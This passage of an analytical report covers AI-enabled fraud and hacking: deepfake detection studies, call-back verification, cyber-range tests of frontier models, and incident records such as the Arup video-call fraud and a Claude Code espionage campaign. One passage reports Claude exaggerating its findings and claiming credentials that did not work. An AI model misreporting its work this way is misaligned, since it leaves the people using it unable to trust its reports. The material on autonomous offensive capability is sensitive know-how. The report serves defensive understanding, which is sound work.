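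*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion, and another experiment in which a fully automated caller obtained sensitive information from many participants. In the paper's own test, 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls, half in generic AI voices, and judged whether each voice was human or AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But two people had recorded all the human clips, and listeners took most of those for AI, so the low score may owe as much to stiff reading as to convincing AI voices.

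### Why the laboratory can mislead

Experiments can make AI impersonation look more dangerous than it is. A participant who hears a clip can't ring the speaker, ask a colleague or take time to think. The clips are short and often clean, while a scammer on a real call has to sustain the impersonation, answer questions and know about the victim's family. Barrington and colleagues recommend asking callers open-ended questions and keeping them talking, which participants in their study couldn't do.

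Experiments can make AI impersonation look less dangerous than it is, because participants in most of these tests expect fakes and listen only for them. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that tests of isolated clips systematically overestimate people's ability to detect fakes, because they leave out the surrounding cues that make a message seem trustworthy. A familiar name on the screen could be such a cue. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) adds that tests with silent video may underestimate how convincing a fake is with a voice.

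Barrington's 61% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of cloned calls that people would detect at home. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, such as the finding that clones pass as human more often than generic AI voices.

Warnings and brief training haven't helped much. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), people who had read a warning about deepfakes and their typical flaws did no better than people who hadn't, and seemed more confident. Participants were on average 78% confident but 66% accurate. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that short training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but not their answers. Longer training might work better. Li's judges with the most AI experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those with the least. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit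 from knowing about chatbots.

### Automatic detectors

Software can pick up traces that people can't hear or see. The detector that Müller compared with human listeners was right more than 94.5% of the time, far more often than they were. But a detector learns from examples of fakes, and criminals may use a generator that produced none of those examples.

Researchers often score detectors by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real recording. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores 50%. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors trained on a collection from 2019. The best scored 94.3% on an older kind of fake but 49.8% on the new videos, where no detector scored above 70%.

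Results on fakes from the internet are similar. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of fakes that people shared or reported in 2024, with 44 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio in 52 languages (*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, 2026). Freely available detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, which is enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy (*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, 2026), which was well below what the sellers advertised (*VendorBench-100*, 2026).

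*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI videos of crises, each set to wrongly flag 5% of real videos. On average they caught about 3% to 8% of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about as good as flagging 5% of all videos at random.

Part of the problem is old training data, which developers can fix. When Shykula's team retrained the strongest detector on clips from one recent generator, its AUC rose above 93% for three commercial generators it had never seen. But retraining on a different generator made the detector worse on average. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent progress comes from shortcuts, which are quirks of a test collection that happen to separate real from fake but don't appear elsewhere.

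Detecting fakes during a phone or video call is also difficult, because most detectors need the whole recording. The German research organisation Fraunhofer is developing a live warning system for video meetings. Another approach is to ask callers to make gestures that a face-swapping program may handle badly. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 live sessions with six people, using software to judge the results, and found that some gestures helped little or not at all.

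### Labels and watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden signal that a voice or video generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. If the signal survives copying and compression, it is better evidence than a detector's estimate. But software can find a watermark only if the generator added one. Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services that don't add them, and some cloning software, like the Bengaluru hospital's, needs no outside service. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a voice is real.

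Visible labels depend even more on cooperation. Toronto Metropolitan University describes an experiment in which people saw deepfake videos on a mock social network, some with a disclaimer, and could click a link and pay. That measures the right thing, which is whether viewers act. Whatever effect disclaimers have on a social network, though, a criminal won't add one to a telephone call. Labels are more useful for honest creators and for platforms that can identify AI content themselves. (Some governments now require them, as the section on laws explains.)

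### When fakes are rare

Even a very good detector would have trouble with ordinary phone calls, because nearly all of them are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 calls in a million are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fake calls and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. In a million calls, it would catch 95 fake ones and wrongly flag about 20,000 genuine ones.

- Fake calls flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
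- Genuine calls flagged: 2% of 999,900 = 19,998
- All calls flagged: 20,093

Only 95 of the 20,093 warnings, or about 0.5%, are correct. A customer who got 200 warnings could expect about one to be correct, and would probably have stopped paying attention long before the 200th. In a laboratory test where half the calls are fake, 98% of the same detector's warnings would be correct.

For half of the warnings to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,000. Alternatively, a bank could use it only on calls that ask for an unusual payment, where fakes are more common. If one in 100 of those calls was fake, about a third of the warnings would be correct, which might be good enough for an employee who can check the flagged calls.

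Even a perfectly accurate detector of synthetic speech would show only whether a voice is artificial, and some honest callers have artificial voices. It would flag Casey Harrell, who speaks through a brain implant and a copy of his old voice, every time he rang his bank, and it would miss a swindler who used his own voice.

### Calling back on a known number

A simple defence against impersonation doesn't require anyone to spot a fake. A person who gets an urgent request for money or access hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number they already had. If the caller claimed to be a grandson in jail and the real grandson answers at home, the story is false, however convincing the voice was.

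Calling the real person to check works because it is easier to confirm whether they made the request than to judge whether a voice is cloned. Even an impostor with a better clone normally can't answer that person's phone. A false alarm does little harm, since an honest caller loses only a few minutes.

The number used to call back has to come from an address book, a bank card or another source that the caller didn't supply. NCC Group combined its cloned voices with a faked caller number, so a familiar number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling. Replying to a suspicious email is also an unreliable check, because the reply may go to an address the sender supplied.

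Fraudsters seem to understand that a check could expose them. BACS notes that in fake-boss scams the real boss is supposedly unavailable by phone, and the payment is always urgent. A company can require staff to confirm any unusual payment through a known number before sending it, however senior the person asking. This also protects junior staff, who may not dare to question a director.

The case for calling back rests more on this reasoning than on trials. Calling back fails if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone line or has an accomplice in the office. The research on people who comply despite their suspicions also suggests that many frightened people won't call back unless it is already a habit. Calling back offers little protection against a fake recording meant for the public, like the one that spread before Slovakia's election, because most voters can't call the candidate.

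## Computer security: tests of AI in attack and defence

Testers don't have to deceive anyone to measure how well an AI model attacks computers. They set up a target, give the model a goal and see whether it succeeds. The result is usually clear, but it applies only to that target, and many targets so far have had no one defending them.

### What the tests measure

An intruder who wants to steal a company's data normally has to find a vulnerability, turn it into a working exploit and then move from the first computer they break into to the one that holds the data. A model can be good at one of these stages and bad at another, so testers use several kinds of test.

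In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. An *exploit benchmark* measures the share of a set of known flaws that the model exploits. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole intrusion, recovering when a step fails.

A perfect score can mean that a test has become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but OpenAI also reported a score of 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The older vulnerabilities may have been easier because the model's training data included descriptions of them. The lower score is the better guide to how the model would do on vulnerabilities it has not seen.

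*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports results from tests that include searching for zero-days in real software and hardware. The table compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for the models. The improvement between the two models was large at every level except the top one, where neither solved any challenges.

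Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures these skills by time horizon. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

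If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, exceeded the faster trend.

It is unclear by how much, because the test had almost no tasks left that were hard enough. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, though AISI estimated that each would take an expert eight to twelve hours. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But the research organisation METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for ordinary software engineering. That fits the earlier point that a company building a better programming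 assistant is likely to make it better at hacking too.

### Simulated intrusions

AISI's first two ranges imitated small company networks. The Last Ones has about 20 computers and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours to complete. Cooling Tower also includes *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic was giving it only to selected users. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of two cyber ranges in the tests, but it failed to complete the other, Cooling Tower. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete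 both.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and has stronger protections than the earlier ranges and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models got in without human help.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
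|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. Twelve out of twelve is harder to explain by chance, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would get a perfect score in only about one test in 20.

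GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The test, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and some news reports said that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building the test with passing it. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to pass it.

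The costs matter because they are low enough for an attacker to try many targets.

To succeed, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI classes a model's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

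### Networks without defenders

The two early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder and responding. These results therefore do not show whether a model could break into a network while a security team was trying to stop it.

That is a big gap, because in a median run a security team would have had 15.4 hours to notice something odd and disconnect the affected computers. A model that tried to stay hidden might have to work more slowly or give up some approaches. For a bank with staff watching its network day and night, the 12 out of 12 result is probably much too pessimistic.

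The test setup may be more realistic for a small firm with nobody monitoring its network. AISI concluded from its April tests that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI recommended ordinary precautions, such as installing updates, controlling access and keeping good logs.

Zero Energy was easier than a real network in several other ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a built-in Windows protection was off, the software lacked the latest updates, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but they were more like an intruder who already has a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

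Other differences could have made the range harder. It had no cloud services or employees, which left fewer ways in and no one to trick with a phishing message. The models had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

AISI ran all of these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not expect the same results. The tests are more relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards, steals the model or later downloads an equally capable one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That warning is reasonable even though the tests had no defenders,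 because an organisation that waits for a test with defenders may have little time left to prepare.

### People working with AI

Most attackers and defenders will use AI as an assistant, at least at first. A model's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it helps the people using it, as Goh and colleagues found with GPT-4 and physicians. The benefit could be larger in computer security than in medicine, because a model can run its own experiments and a person can quickly check whether an exploit works.

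AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people with similar skills to work with or without AI on the same practice network. A similar trial for defenders could count the flaws each group repaired and the working features it broke. Such trials would also help researchers estimate marginal risk, because the group without AI would show what attackers can already do.

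A case from July 2026 suggests that AI's help can be considerable. An Anthropic researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but who was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, worked with Mythos Preview and found a serious weakness that the experts had missed. The model seems to have done most of the work, since the human input was largely project management. There was no comparison group, however, so nobody knows how far the researcher would have got alone.

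### A weakness found before anyone used the software

The weakness was in HAWK, a *digital signature scheme*, which lets a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new schemes that would resist such an attack. HAWK was among the candidates still under consideration after two years of expert review.

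Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that about 60 hours of work by Claude, costing roughly $100,000, effectively halved HAWK's key strength. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

Halving the key strength reduces the work of breaking a key by far more than half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a key with b bits of strength takes about 2^b steps to break, so each lost bit halves the work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break. The designers could have compensated by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

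Finding the flaw counts as a benefit because no one was relying on HAWK, so nobody's data was exposed and no company had to replace anything. If the flaw had been found ten years after adoption, HAWK might have been built into phones, payment systems and cars, and each maker would have had to replace it while attackers tried to exploit the flaw.

The security company Entrust, in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), says the episode shows that the standards process is working, and notes that researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in 2022. The process did stop a weak scheme from becoming a standard. But the human reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, and AI that can find such flaws makes the public safer only if someone who intends to publish them looks first. A hostile government with an equally good model could have found this one, kept it secret and waited for the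 world to adopt HAWK.

With algorithms already in use, a discovery is much riskier, as the December 2026 announcement in the case studies shows.

Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The attack does not affect full AES, but cryptographers study weakened versions to learn how much security margin the full one has. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK result was easier to confirm because they could run it. If models keep producing results at this pace, expert checking could become a bottleneck, as repairs did in the earlier example of the defender with 3,000 flaws.

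### Proofs that some flaws are absent

An AI system that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, but one that proves a flaw is absent mostly helps defenders, because an attacker can only learn from the proof to look elsewhere.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. Ordinary testing can try only some of the possible inputs, because even a 100-byte input, enough for about 100 letters, has more than 10^240 possible values. A proof can cover all of them, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. But writing these proofs has been laborious, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

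In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source *libraries*, collections of code that many programs share. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software automatically. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), more than any team of people could write by hand in a reasonable time.

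While trying to prove properties of software, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In some cases it patched the bugs before proving the property.

The proofs are narrower than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. Some of them, for example, show that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program does one thing at a time and runs on a particular family of chips, called RISC-V. A guarantee like that doesn't cover:

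- longer inputs
- parts of the library that the test program never uses
- programs that do several things at once
- other kinds of chip
- other kinds of mistake, such as showing one patient's records to another

Memory errors are still well worth ruling out, because attackers have long used them to take over computers.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof shows only that a program meets its *specification*, the exact description of what it should do. A program that meets its specification can still be insecure if the specification leaves out a way to attack it. The warning is sound, though they work for a company that sells formal verification and so have an interest in saying that it still takes expertise. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to restate some of the company's software in mathematical form, which led to 16 proposed fixes.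 They accept that the bugs were real, but not that the exercise showed the rest of the code to be correct.

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries are about compiled code, the instructions that the chip runs. This avoids a common weakness of proofs about a simplified model of a program, because the model might differ from the program itself. The proofs still depend on an accurate description of the chip.

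Proofs can also help with automated repair. If Claude patches a memory error and then proves that no such error remains, the proof checks the patch without relying on Claude's opinion of it. But the proof can't show that the software still does its job, since a program that rejects every input also never crashes. An independent test of a repair tool would have to check that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works, preferably on software the developer didn't choose. Anthropic's figure of 123 libraries counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often Claude would succeed on other software.

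### How far open-weight models trail

Giving defenders a capable model first helps only until attackers get something as good, and the easiest substitutes to get are open-weight models.

In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, put open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. It put the average lag in general ability since January at four months. The gap may be wider in hacking because the best closed models improved sharply at it in the spring.

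AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar figure in July. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed as well on separate tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

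The open-weight models were also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model would match it by about early November, and another would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, in May or June 2027. These dates are rough, and AISI warned that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

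In Commey's illustration, sophisticated adversaries needed 13 months to find a substitute. A lag of six to seven months is about half that. Opportunistic criminals can also get a model once it is free to download.

The best open-weight model AISI tested in summer 2026 could do about as much on The Last Ones as a closed model from November 2025, well short of Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was therefore premature in arguing that June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. Restricted access could still give defenders some months to repair flaws, and whether that justified the drawbacks depends on how many they repaired in that time.

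For some attacks, though, criminals don't need the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Restricting a frontier model can't prevent this, but software makers can reduce the danger by sending users each fix sooner after publishing it.

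## Fraud and break-ins: what complaint records and incident reports show

Experiments and practice networks can show what AI could do to people and computers. To learn what criminals have done with it, researchers rely on victims' complaints and on reports from companies that investigate break-ins. These records document real losses, but AI's role in those losses is often a guess.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

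The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans can report losses from online crime. In 2025 the center received about a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes 22,364 of the complaints, about 2%, as AI-related. They account for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total.

A complaint gets this label if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review some complaints, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI, so the count can be too low or too high. A grandfather who never suspects that the voice on the phone was a clone has no reason to mention AI. Someone who loses money to a fake fund promising profits from an "AI trading robot" probably will mention it, even if the criminals wrote every message themselves.

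| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to this type of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other false relationships | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | 0.9% |

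(*Business email compromise* is a scam in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment. The FBI's full breakdown by type leaves out about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints.)

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos in which celebrities or executives recommend an investment. It attributes only a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, the much better-known calls that use a cloned voice to fake a family emergency.

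The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost victims more than $8 billion, and takes the gap between that and $632 million to show that many victims don't realise AI may have been involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would be just as wide if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making each scam more profitable. Investment fraud, which has the highest average loss of the common types, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. Within investment fraud, they are $145,000 and $118,500. AI may not explain even that gap, since people who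 lose more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so these figures are little evidence that AI fraud falls especially on older people.

These numbers cannot show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because the FBI did not apply the AI-related label in 2023 or 2024. A rise in 2026 would be ambiguous too, since it could partly reflect the public learning to suspect AI.

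### The Arup video call

Companies and officials most often cite a fraud that took place in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong finance office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain and asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing.

The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The fraud came to light about a week after the first message, when the employee checked with head office.

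Hong Kong's police described the case that February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The police said the fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available video. The fake participants barely interacted with the employee beyond asking for a self-introduction and giving instructions, and the call ended abruptly. Arup said nobody had broken into its computer systems.

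The fakes therefore faced an easier task than the AI systems in the live-conversation experiments, which had to answer whatever a judge said. A junior employee in a meeting with senior managers expects to listen. The call also overcame a suspicion the employee already had, an effect that a laboratory test of detection can't measure. A call to the real chief financial officer on a known number would have exposed the fraud.

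It is harder to say how much of Arup's $25.6 million loss to blame on AI. Fraudsters were impersonating bosses long before they could fake a video call. In 2016 the Austrian aircraft-parts maker FACC lost about €50 million to a scam that used fake emails from its chief executive. Arup's employee, however, doubted a written message and might not have paid without the call. The marginal risk from deepfakes is the loss that fraudsters could not have caused with email alone, and no one knows how large that is.

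Cases this large also make yearly totals unreliable. Arup's loss equaled 84% of what US victims lost in 2025 to business email compromise that the FBI classed as AI-related, so a single additional US case of that size would have nearly doubled the total.

### Impersonated ministers

In early February 2025, several of Italy's richest business people received calls from someone who sounded like Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, or from people who claimed to work for him. The callers urgently asked for money to free Italian journalists supposedly held hostage abroad, and promised that the Bank of Italy would pay it back. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. The police later froze the money in a Dutch bank account.

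News reports usually describe the voice as an AI clone, but *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of attacks, lists the AI use only as "suspected", its lowest grade of evidence. It lists the Arup case as "confirmed", its highest. A good human mimic on a short phone call could have fooled someone who had no reason to doubt the minister. This case had famous victims and a police investigation, so the evidence is presumably even weaker for most people who report a strange call.

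The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone was impersonating senior US officials in messages. In June an impostor used an AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that reporters obtained. Officials said the attempts failed. In December the FBI warned that the impersonation of senior officials was continuing.

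The State Department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Deceiving a minister might have done serious harm that would not have appeared in any table of fraud losses, so the $7 million that Americans lost to AI-related government impersonation is a poor measure of this threat.

### A ledger of reported attacks

No government publishes a count of AI-assisted attacks the way it does for burglaries. The best substitute is probably *AI Hacking Incidents*, which collects reports from AI companies, security firms, governments and the press. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

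| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

If reports continue at the same rate, 2026 will end with about 200, two and a half times as many as 2025.

The ledger grades the evidence in each case. It lists 146 attacks as "confirmed", meaning an AI company, a victim, a government or the main investigator said the attackers used AI and had evidence such as a recording or the AI company's own logs. Another 110 are "strong", meaning a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI, for example from the style of the attackers' code. The remaining 33 are "suspected".

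A confirmed entry shows that the attackers used AI, but not that the attack succeeded or that AI made a difference. The ledger includes failed attempts, such as one that used a fake voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password-storage company. In 197 of the 289 cases, AI only assisted a person.

The site warns that its counts show "what got noticed and written up". If the real number of attacks had stayed the same since 2025, but security firms had become two and a half times as likely to look for signs of AI and publish what they found, the ledger would show the same rise. Nobody believes the real number stayed the same, but the ledger can't show how much of the rise comes from more attacks and how much from more searching and reporting.

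The right-hand column of the table is more informative. AI did some of the attack work itself in 16% of the reported attacks in 2025 and 45% in 2026. Extra attention to AI in general would raise both columns without changing the percentage. Journalists and security firms probably prefer to write about autonomous attacks, which could still make the percentage misleading. But it moved in the same direction as the results of the simulated intrusions.

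AI companies have a closer view of some attackers because they can read what their users ask for. Anthropic, for instance, has studied 832 accounts that it banned. These records can show what users were trying to do, which someone investigating after a break-in can only infer. But they leave out attackers the company failed to catch and those who run open-weight models on their own computers. And if a company gets better at catching skilled attackers, its banned users will look more skilled from year to year even if attackers in general have not changed.

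### Hundreds of firewalls and a spying campaign

AI helped attackers at different levels of skill in two campaigns. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Someone who controls a firewall has a good starting point for attacking the network behind it.

The attackers got in through firewalls whose owners had left the controls open to the internet behind a weak password, so they did not need a previously unknown software flaw. Amazon judged that the attackers had limited skill and that commercial AI services had let them work on a scale that would once have taken a larger or more capable team. They usually abandoned well-protected networks for easier ones.

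Brundage and colleagues expected this in 2018, when they wrote that AI would let attackers expand existing kinds of attack. A second login check, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped many of these break-ins regardless of how much AI the attackers had.

The other campaign was espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (2026) describes the case as a forerunner of later ones.

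That percentage measures the share of tasks AI did and treats all tasks equally, though one human decision about whom to attack may matter more than a hundred automated searches. Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so people still had to check the results. Even so, a group that hands over most of the routine work to AI can attack more organisations with the same staff.

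Investigators have since seen much faster attacks. The French article on Google's findings describes ARTEX, an attack platform made up of several AI agents. Google's security company Mandiant reported on it in October 2026. In one campaign the attackers got deep into a victim's systems in 15 minutes. The same article describes thieves who take over other people's AI accounts and run up charges that the owners must pay, sometimes more than $100,000 for a single day. Stolen AI access was worth little before there were powerful models to misuse, so this is one of the few harms in these records that AI created rather than made worse.

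### An attack that ran without a human

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes what the company's analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end. It also says that attackers are moving from simple chatbot requests toward teams of autonomous agents.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's researchers found a server that held an AI system, which they named exploit_agent, along with data from its victims. The system looked for newly published patches and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Notes in its code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a government. The stolen data suggested that the operator was targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education.

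Google has not said how many organisations the system broke into, as Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Google found data from victims, so the system broke into at least one. But without a count of successes and failures, nobody can tell whether exploit_agent worked on most of its targets or only a few. The French article adds that such tools still make mistakes and that defenders can often spot them easily.

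"Without a human" refers only to finding and exploiting flaws, which Google says no longer needed anyone's attention. Previous AI attacks often needed skilled hackers "to guide them or fix mistakes", according to a Politico report that Davidov (2026) quotes in *Google spots first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack by Russian-speaking hackers targeting France*. In the new attack, people still built the system, paid for its access to AI models and presumably meant to profit from what it stole.

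Google's other statements fit this narrower reading. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports that Google's analysts put the threat at Stage 5 of their scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026) relays a forecast from Google that simple attacks with little or no human involvement could appear within three months, and complex ones within six. This forecast suggests that fully automated attacks, in the strict sense, had not yet arrived.

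The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks on its own. Google's discovery doesn't refute this, because a system that attacks websites with known, unrepaired flaws is making many short attacks, and its reliability is unknown. The two OpenAI models that completed the Zero Energy range are better evidence that the February finding is out of date. But that network had no defenders, and nobody has documented a real attack of the same length that ran unattended.

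The attackers' choice of flaws matters more for defenders than whether a person was watching. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Every flaw that exploit_agent attacked already had a published patch. An organisation that installed patches within hours would have been a much harder target, though many organisations take weeks.

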